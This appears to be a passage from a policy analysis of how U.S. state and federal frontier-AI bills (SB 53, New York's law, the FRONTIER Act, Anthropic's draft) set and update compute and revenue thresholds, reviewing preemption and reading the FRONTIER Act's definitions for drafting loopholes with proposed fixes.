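California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions but cannot make them. It must send its first recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and none seem to have appeared by the start of December 2026. The proposals in the state's November report on AI safety are not binding either. If legislators accepted the department's advice in 2027, an ordinary bill would normally take effect in January 2028. If efficiency triples each year, developers would by then need only a third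 of the compute they needed a year earlier to reach the same ability. The advisory reports required in New York and Illinois have the same weakness.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would leave Congress in control of its threshold. The bill would make developers submit models above 10^26 operations for federal testing. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That requires both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, which is the same process Congress could use to amend the law itself. The sponsors may have wanted Congress to keep this control because the bill bans the release of a covered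 model whose developer doesn't take part, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

### A threshold that can only rise

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. This decision must take into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of training, inflation and the effect on regulated companies.

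These instructions conflict if small models become dangerous. Suppose the Under Secretary finds in 2029 that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The criteria call for a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary has no power to set one. A court would probably treat "increase" as the limit of the power and the criteria as guidance on how to use it. The Under Secretary could only leave the threshold unchanged and ask Congress to lower it.

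The one-way rule assures small developers that no official can extend the law to them, which answers the worry about overreach that Arnold and Bernardo describe. Inflation and cheaper hardware are also reasons to raise a threshold. But an official can misjudge an increase, and it's unclear whether a successor could reverse it. Agencies can normally repeal their own regulations, but a company that the increase had exempted could argue that repeal would lower the threshold, which the bill doesn't allow.

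The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation. This timetable would better suit a power that could also extend coverage, since six months' notice would help companies about to become covered, whereas every change under this bill releases companies from coverage.

The courts might add to the upward pressure on thresholds, because federal judges hear a case only from someone who has suffered or is about to suffer a concrete injury. If the Under Secretary unreasonably refused to raise a threshold, a developer could point to its compliance costs as the injury. A member of the public who faced a slightly higher risk of catastrophe after an increase would find it much harder to show one.

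Congress could meet both concerns by letting the official move the compute figure up or down by at most a factor of three in a year, and never outside the range from 10^25 to 10^27. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^25 operations would know that it couldn't become covered for at least a year. It would have less certainty after that, because the official needs room to respond to more efficient training.

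### Thresholds that follow a formula

A legislature can write a formula into the law so that the threshold changes without anyone having to decide to change it. American merger law requires companies to notify the government of deals above a certain value, and since 2005 that value has changed every year with the size of the economy. It rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025 without a new vote in Congress.

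A frontier law could similarly cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The number of covered models would then grow much more slowly. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 notable models in that range for 2030, while its other scenarios have 3 and 56.

The merger formula works because the government publishes the size of the economy, but nobody publishes the size of the largest training run. Developers couldn't calculate the threshold without their competitors' secrets, so a regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce the threshold each year. One company could also raise the threshold for everyone else. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, and that run grew from 10^27 to 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 10^27. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, although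 its abilities hadn't changed. The law could keep models covered once they qualified, but a new model with the same abilities would still be exempt.

Such a formula responds to growth at the frontier but not to gains in efficiency. Legislators who care more about efficiency could schedule the threshold to fall, for example by half every year unless the regulator publishes reasons to stop. The law would then apply more widely if the regulator did nothing, so companies would have an incentive to give it good evidence. But if the regulator were too short of staff to stop the schedule, the law would eventually cover universities and small companies for no reason.

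### What legislatures may delegate

The American constitution doesn't require a one-way power. Congress may let officials fill in the details of a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court used that phrase in 1928, in *J.W. Hampton*, when it upheld a law that let the president raise or lower tariffs by up to half to equalise production costs at home and abroad. A law that let an official move a threshold in either direction, within limits and for stated reasons, looks very similar.

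Congress would, however, find it hard to reverse an official's bad decision. In the EU, either the Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act on its own. The Supreme Court ruled this out for Congress in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), holding that a vote to cancel an official's decision must pass both chambers and go to the president. A president who supported the decision could then veto the reversal. That is a good reason to put limits on such decisions in the original law.

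California's Supreme Court has already accepted a formula that depends on other people's choices. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), it upheld a proposal to pay one city's firefighters at least the average of what Los Angeles city and county paid theirs. The court reasoned that Los Angeles had its own motives for keeping pay sensible. A similar argument would support a relative compute threshold, since no company would spend billions of dollars on a training run just to exempt its rivals. A company might exaggerate the size of a run, though, if the regulator doesn't check.

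An agency with valid authority can still be slow or biased. It depends on a few developers for its evidence, and those developers know how each possible threshold would affect them. An advisory department can publish an excellent report that no legislator turns into a bill. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to one official appointed by the Commerce Secretary, so an administration opposed to the law could raise the thresholds, and later administrations would have to seek help from Congress. Requiring the official to publish the evidence for each decision would make such a change easier to notice, but some of that evidence would be trade secrets.

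### How SB 53 became narrower

Companies can influence a definition more easily while it is still a draft. In California, for example, successive texts changed a lot in a short time.

SB 1047 passed the Legislature in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month and wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He also objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Arnold and Bernardo say that the bill's final draft had no updating mechanism except an inflation adjustment. That seems wrong, because the final text would have let California's Government Operations Agency reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027.

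Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first kept a similar power. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a text that let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation every year. The power had a limit much like the purpose clause that Arnold and Bernardo recommend. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, might pose substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the Legislature a proposal rather than add them to the definition himself.

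The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists that power among the provisions removed "to address opposition concerns".

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with duties | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, and some fine-tuned versions | Every foundation model of a developer that had trained one above 10^26 | Only models above 10^26 |
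| Company-size test | None | None in the text; the committee then proposed revenue of $100 million | Revenue of $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Who could change the definition | A state agency, by regulation | The Attorney General, by regulation | The Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 100 people or $1 billion, from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from one incident |
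| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None in the text; the committee then proposed them from 2030 | None |

The change to the first row opened a large gap, because the enacted law exempts a smaller model distilled from a company's largest one. The July text would have required a company that trained one model above 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model it released, whatever its size. That would have covered distilled models without a distillation clause like New York's.

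The deleted phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" could also have covered a campaign of thousands of small cyberattacks that each do little harm. The July text counted loss of control as a critical safety incident if it damaged "rights in money or property", while the enacted version requires death or bodily injury. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably have met the July condition, since responding to a break-in costs money. Another change broadened the law by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50.

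The analysis doesn't give the opponents' reasons for each change. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. A fair objection to the Attorney General's power was that the official who sues companies would also have decided which ones he could sue. Legislators could have met that objection by giving the power to another agency, but they left the state with no regulator able to change the definition.

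The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic endorsed the narrower bill after considering why SB 1047 had failed, and said that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The speed of the changes made them hard to assess. The amended text is dated 5 September, and the committee heard it six days later. In its analysis, the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

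### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed a broader law than California's, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Such agreements are common in New York and let a governor renegotiate a definition after both chambers have voted. Hochul said building on California's framework created a common benchmark for the leading technology states.

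The March 2026 amendments both narrowed and widened the law's coverage. Deleting the distillation clause removed smaller copies of frontier models from the law. Deleting the $100 million cost test widened coverage, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations now counts however cheap computing becomes. The new revenue test moved well-funded laboratories without sales into the lighter tier. A company that operates in both California and New York can now use one definition, but New York's law now shares any gaps in California's wording.

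### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 figure

The dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill was partly about where coverage should start. On 17 October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

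He is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. By mid-2025 Epoch AI's list already included models above it from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, and the French start-up Mistral. At the rental price used earlier, a training run at 10^25 costs about $14 million. But according to Baker Botts, the framework behind the draft would also limit coverage to developers with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending. If the private draft keeps that test, a start-up would not be covered just because it spent $14 million on a training run.

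The objection has more force over a longer period. As computing gets cheaper, the 10^25 figure will exclude fewer companies, and coverage will depend mostly on the company test. Many ordinary software companies may eventually earn $500 million from products with AI in them. The draft would still cover them only if they trained a large model of their own or possibly, depending on how it counts fine-tuning compute, fine-tuned someone else's.

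Anthropic's position invites suspicion because, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out, the company would be regulated by rules it wrote. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The public evidence suggests that the draft's coverage would not help Anthropic by burdening smaller rivals, because the lower compute figure takes in more of Anthropic's own models and the company test spares its smaller competitors. Anthropic would benefit more clearly from the draft's limits on government power. The draft would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from acting to suspend a model, and Commerce would need a judge's order. In June 2026, export-control restrictions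 forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks.

### One definition in place of several

Federal preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject, can change every state's coverage at once. Supporters argue that companies should not have to follow many different rules. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, replied that states had acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, also opposed taking power from the states.

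The patchwork of state frontier laws is currently small because the three states share a compute threshold and a revenue test. A federal law would replace that shared definition with another. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, kept the states' $500 million revenue figure (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). By July the FRONTIER Act had its own test, combining revenue with AI spending. If it displaced the state laws, a software company with high revenue but modest AI spending would no longer face heavier duties in all three states, while a laboratory with modest revenue but heavy AI spending would face them.

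The June draft also had a broader ban, which would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models but not how people use them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that this ban and the federal transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a definition, which few of the other updating methods do. But if Congress failed to agree, the federal duties would end on the same day as the ban, and states would need to have laws ready.

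*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act would still displace the three states' frontier laws. Anthropic's draft would similarly override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The company had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to CNA. Its critics dispute whether its draft is strong enough to meet that condition.

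Preemption also makes mistakes in the national definition more serious. At present, if one state leaves a gap, another can close it. With a single federal definition, every company can use the same gap, and an Under Secretary who raised the threshold to 10^27 would exempt more models nationwide. States could not regulate those models if the law barred state rules even for models with no federal duties.

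Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

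This kind of preemption sets a national minimum and lets states go further, but it would not give companies a single definition. It would also lead to disputes over what "less stringent" means. California's law would regulate the software company above more heavily than the federal bill, but it allows 15 days to report an incident, while the bill allows 72 hours. A judge could compare the two laws as a whole or duty by duty. If the judge compared them duty by duty, the company might follow the federal deadline for incidents and California's rules for its framework, and it would still have to check its revenue under one law and its spending under the other.

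## One federal bill read for loopholes

A loophole is easiest to close before a bill passes, when a committee can rewrite the sentence. After that, closing it takes a new bill, which the companies that benefit from the loophole can lobby against. Legislators and outside critics can find many loopholes early by reading a draft as a hostile lawyer would.

### How to test a draft

The method has four steps:

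1. List every term the bill defines.
2. Find every place where the bill uses each term, including inside other definitions.
3. Invent a company that wants to escape a particular duty, and decide who owns it, what it has trained and who uses the model.
4. Apply the words literally to that company, ignoring what the drafters probably meant.

The second step matters because drafters often write a definition with one use in mind, and the definition can fail when the bill uses it again many pages later. If the invented company escapes, the reader asks whether a court would accept its argument and then rewrites the sentence. The reader also needs to test the new sentence on an ordinary company that isn't trying to escape anything, in case it covers too much.

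### What machines can find

Tracing terms through a long text is tedious, so researchers have tested whether language models can find loopholes. Much of this work uses tax law, where tax authorities have published many examples.

For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme assembled 36 American tax-avoidance schemes, mostly from the tax authority's public list of suspect transactions. Writing out each scheme in steps took at least nine hours of expert time. They also made a second version of each scheme, changing one step so that it plainly failed.

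The researchers then asked models whether each scheme was viable, meaning that it had enough legal basis to help a taxpayer avoid penalties. Without seeing the experts' legal analysis, three reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each accepted 34 or 35 of the 36 working schemes, but also 12 to 20 of the 36 broken ones. When asked the stricter question of whether a scheme was legally correct, the models rejected every broken version. That result is weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until the models rejected them all.

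At this rate of false alarms, a model that checked 50 possible loopholes in a bill, five of them real, would probably catch all five but also flag 15 to 25 of the others. A lawyer would have to check 20 to 30 arguments to find the five real ones, which might still be quicker than starting from nothing.

Two older models also invented 72 schemes from only the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. An expert judged that 18 worked, and one appeared to be new. In that scheme, a fund makes two opposite bets and closes the losing one while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. Other investors then put in money, and the fund closes the winning bet later in the year. If one bet loses $100, the other gains $100, and the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 30% in between, the taxpayer reports a $90 loss and a $30 gain, although the fund broke even. Models were much worse at judging such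 schemes. Newer models graded some of them, and their grades only loosely matched the expert's.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, ran a test closer to legislative drafting. Lawyers planted serious flaws in existing statutes. In one statute, they narrowed some definitions so that it still read normally but no longer covered conduct that most people would expect to be illegal. Six models received the original and altered texts and were told to review them for Australia's parliamentary drafting office. The best model scored 10%, with a margin of error that included zero. The test gave credit only for finding the planted flaw, not for finding other real ones, and it didn't measure false alarms.

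Models may do better when given a specific goal, such as avoiding a particular tax, than when asked to find anything that might be wrong. The two studies differ too much to prove this, but the possibility is a reason to give a model an invented company as well as the bill.

Another approach is to translate a law into a program that applies it the same way every time. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) tried this on a tax rule for home sales. The rule tells some married couples to use one of two limits, "whichever is applicable", without making clear which applies. In their example, the couple could exclude either $500,000 or $375,000 of profit. OpenAI's GPT-4o detected the conflict with only one of three prompting methods, while a logic program found it every time. But the researchers already knew about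 the conflict and had written both readings into the program, so it's unclear whether the program would find an unknown one.

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) simulated taxpayers trying out transactions within a formal version of the law and looked for suspiciously profitable ones. They suggest testing every new law this way, but found that language models weren't good enough at translating legal rules into code. Translation should be easier for a frontier AI law, which is far shorter than a tax code, though words such as "material" would be hard to translate.

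These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and there appears to be no comparable published test of the stronger 2026 models. Companies can use the same tools, which is partly why Blair-Stanek and colleagues kept 31 of their 36 schemes private.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The FRONTIER Act defines 22 terms. Tracing them by hand reveals at least four places where the literal meaning probably differs from what the sponsors intended. The analysis below is original, and no court has considered its arguments. It uses the copy dated 22 July 2026 from the sponsors' offices, which may differ slightly from the official print.

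No later text appears to have been public by the start of December. According to Saxena, Representative Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Representative Trahan's reported revision gives the sponsors another chance to fix the wording.

Drafters shouldn't rely on judges to correct their mistakes. A 2005 law on class actions gave parties "not less than 7 days" to ask for certain appeals, when Congress evidently meant not more than seven. Several federal appeals courts read "less" as "more", but another refused to. Congress corrected the text in 2009.

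### An affiliate with no intermediary

The bill's size tests count a company's affiliates, but only those linked to it by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this wording includes the company's grandparent company but not its parent.

In a hypothetical case, a retail group with revenue of $20 billion a year owns an AI laboratory through a holding company. The laboratory has trained a frontier model, has no sales and has spent $12 billion on AI in three years. The holding company is an intermediary, so the group's revenue counts and the laboratory has the heaviest duties. If the group dissolves the holding company and owns the laboratory directly, the laboratory can argue that its revenue is zero and only the light duties apply. A group that had always owned its laboratory directly could make the same argument.

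California's SB 53 covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The federal drafters may have shortened a phrase like this and lost the word "directly". The June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), already contained the mistake, and seven weeks of rewriting did not fix it.

A court would probably include direct owners, because there is no sensible reason to count a distant owner and ignore a closer one. The announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office also says the bill focuses oversight on "the largest developers". But the company would have a serious case. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held a fired employee to a law's definition of "whistleblower", which required a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. He had complained only to his managers,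 so the law didn't protect him. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), the Court refused to restore words that Congress had apparently dropped from the bankruptcy code by accident.

A repaired definition could read:

> An affiliate is any entity that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controller. In each case, control may be direct or through one or more intermediaries.

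### Two uses of "substantial modification"

The bill defines "substantial modification" as a change in how a frontier model "is deployed". This definition suits the rule on new transparency reports, but the bill also uses the term in its compute count. That count includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" of an earlier model.

A developer could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then give it another 4 × 10^25 of general training on newer data. It would argue that the second stage fits none of the listed categories, because the original run had ended, the new training was too general to be fine-tuning, and it didn't change how customers reached the model. The definition also covers only changes to a frontier model, and the earlier model wasn't one. On this argument, the count stays at 8 × 10^25 and the developer has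 no duties for the model, although the true total is 1.2 × 10^26.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must write criteria, but they may not settle this, because they cover only modifications "to a frontier model" and the earlier model had not yet crossed the threshold.

A court would probably reject the developer's argument. The bill's main test is how much computing power went into training, and further training plainly counts. The list of stages follows the word "includes", which normally introduces examples rather than a complete list. Judges can also set a definition aside where it makes no sense. In *Lawson v. Suwannee Fruit & Steamship Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court declined to use a law's own definition of "disability" in one clause because doing so would have defeated the clause's purpose.

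The confusion may have started with a change of vocabulary. SB 53 counts "other material modifications" and doesn't define them. The federal bill uses "material modification" for changes to a company's safety framework, so its drafters needed another phrase for the compute count and chose one that they had also defined. A better sentence would avoid both phrases:

> The count includes all computing used to train the model, in the original run or at any later stage, and all computing used to train any earlier model from which the developer made it.

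The bill would also need to set a minimum amount of new training if Congress wanted to exempt companies that only slightly adjust a very large open model.

### A model still in training

Under the bill, a model is a foundation model only if it is "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". Every frontier model must be a foundation model, so this condition affects almost everything else in the bill.

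Spies could copy an unfinished model just after its training passes 10^26 operations, before anyone outside the company has access to it or any employee has put it to work. The company could argue that the model isn't yet a foundation model, so no frontier model was stolen and no incident report is due. It could make the same argument against an emergency order to stop the training run.

The government would have good arguments that the bill covers models before release. The bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only "initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model's "development" as well as its use. Engineers also usually test partly trained copies, often from several states, and a court could treat that testing as use in interstate commerce.

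But the company could point to the June draft, which defined a foundation model without the commerce condition. Congress's powers over business depend largely on interstate commerce, so the drafters probably added the condition to keep the bill within those powers. The company would reply that the added words must have some effect. In *Gulf Oil Corp. v. Copp Paving Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court treated "in commerce" as narrower than "affecting commerce", and held that certain competition laws did not cover asphalt sold only within California for use in interstate highways.

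A court would probably find that the bill covers a model that employees were already testing, but the result is less certain for a model that nobody had used. The same dispute could arise over a finished model that a laboratory uses only inside one building, although the summary from Rep. Trahan's office makes clear that the sponsors wanted reports on internal use.

The repair is to separate the kind of model from the constitutional link:

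> A foundation model may be in training, in internal use or available to others. This Act applies to frontier developers whose activities are in or affect interstate or foreign commerce.

The first sentence would replace the definition's commerce condition and keep its three technical requirements. The drafters should also change the definition of a frontier model, which covers only a model that "was trained" above the threshold. A model doesn't clearly qualify if its training run is planned for 3 × 10^26 operations but has only reached 5 × 10^25. SB 53 deals with this by counting the compute a developer "intends to use".

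### References to subsections that don't exist

The bill defines a frontier developer as one that trains a frontier model with enough computing power to meet the specifications in "subsection (l)". Section 2, which contains the definitions, has no subsections, only paragraphs numbered 1 to 22. Section 4 has a subsection (l), but it concerns yearly reports to Congress.

A bold company could argue that since the specifications don't exist, nobody can meet them, so nobody is a frontier developer. If that argument succeeded, almost all of the bill would apply to no one. The company could also challenge any increase in the thresholds, because the Under Secretary's power to raise them relies on the same kind of reference.

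A court would almost certainly reject this reading. The letter *l* is the twelfth in the alphabet, and paragraph 12 defines a frontier model. The other five letters the bill uses for definitions, *k*, *o*, *p*, *t* and *v*, also match the right paragraphs. The drafters evidently changed letters to numbers and forgot to update the references. In *Chickasaw Nation v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court treated a misplaced cross-reference in a tribal gambling law as a drafting mistake and disregarded it.

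The best repair removes the reference, since the definition of a frontier model already contains the compute threshold:

> A frontier developer is an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

The references elsewhere need paragraph numbers, such as "section 2(12)". Another reference may be out of date. When considering an increase, the Under Secretary must weigh its effect on companies "subject to sections 5 and 6", but the main duties are in sections 4 and 5. Converting letters to numbers wouldn't catch an error like that, so someone has to check every reference by hand.

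### Which flaws matter most

The ranking below weighs what a company would escape against the chance that a court would let it. The chances are rough judgements.

| Rank | Flaw | What the company would escape | Chance of success in court | Would a purpose clause cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct owners left out | Framework, audit, registration and internal-risk reports | Substantial | Probably not |
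| 2 | Models in training unclear | Theft reports and emergency orders before first use | Moderate | Yes, if it mentioned training |
| 3 | Later training left out of the count | All duties for the model | Low | Largely |
| 4 | References to missing subsections | Almost the whole bill | Very low | Not needed |

The affiliate flaw ranks first because the literal text favours the company and the exemption could last for years. States couldn't easily fill the gap, since the bill would stop them from imposing their own framework or audit requirements. The leading independent laboratories would probably meet the size tests by themselves, so the flaw matters mainly for laboratories inside larger corporate groups.

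Even a weak argument can be useful to a company if it delays enforcement. A developer that loses its case after two years might already have skipped two audits. Daily fines make delay less attractive, but a judge may impose only a small fine if the law was badly written.

The FRONTIER Act has no purpose clause, which is a statement of what a law is for. Congress could add one stating that the law aims to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier models during training, internal use and release. Judges use such clauses to choose between plausible readings, so this one would help most in deciding how the Act applies to unfinished models, and it would support counting all later training. It would do little to fix the affiliate definition, which is clear but wrong. An anti-avoidance clause would not reliably help there either, because a group that has always owned its laboratory directly hasn't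 arranged its ownership to escape the law.

The purpose clause would also need careful wording. Obernolte's announcement describes the need to regulate "without undermining American innovation". If the clause included that aim alongside safety, a company could cite it to support the narrower reading whenever a provision was ambiguous.
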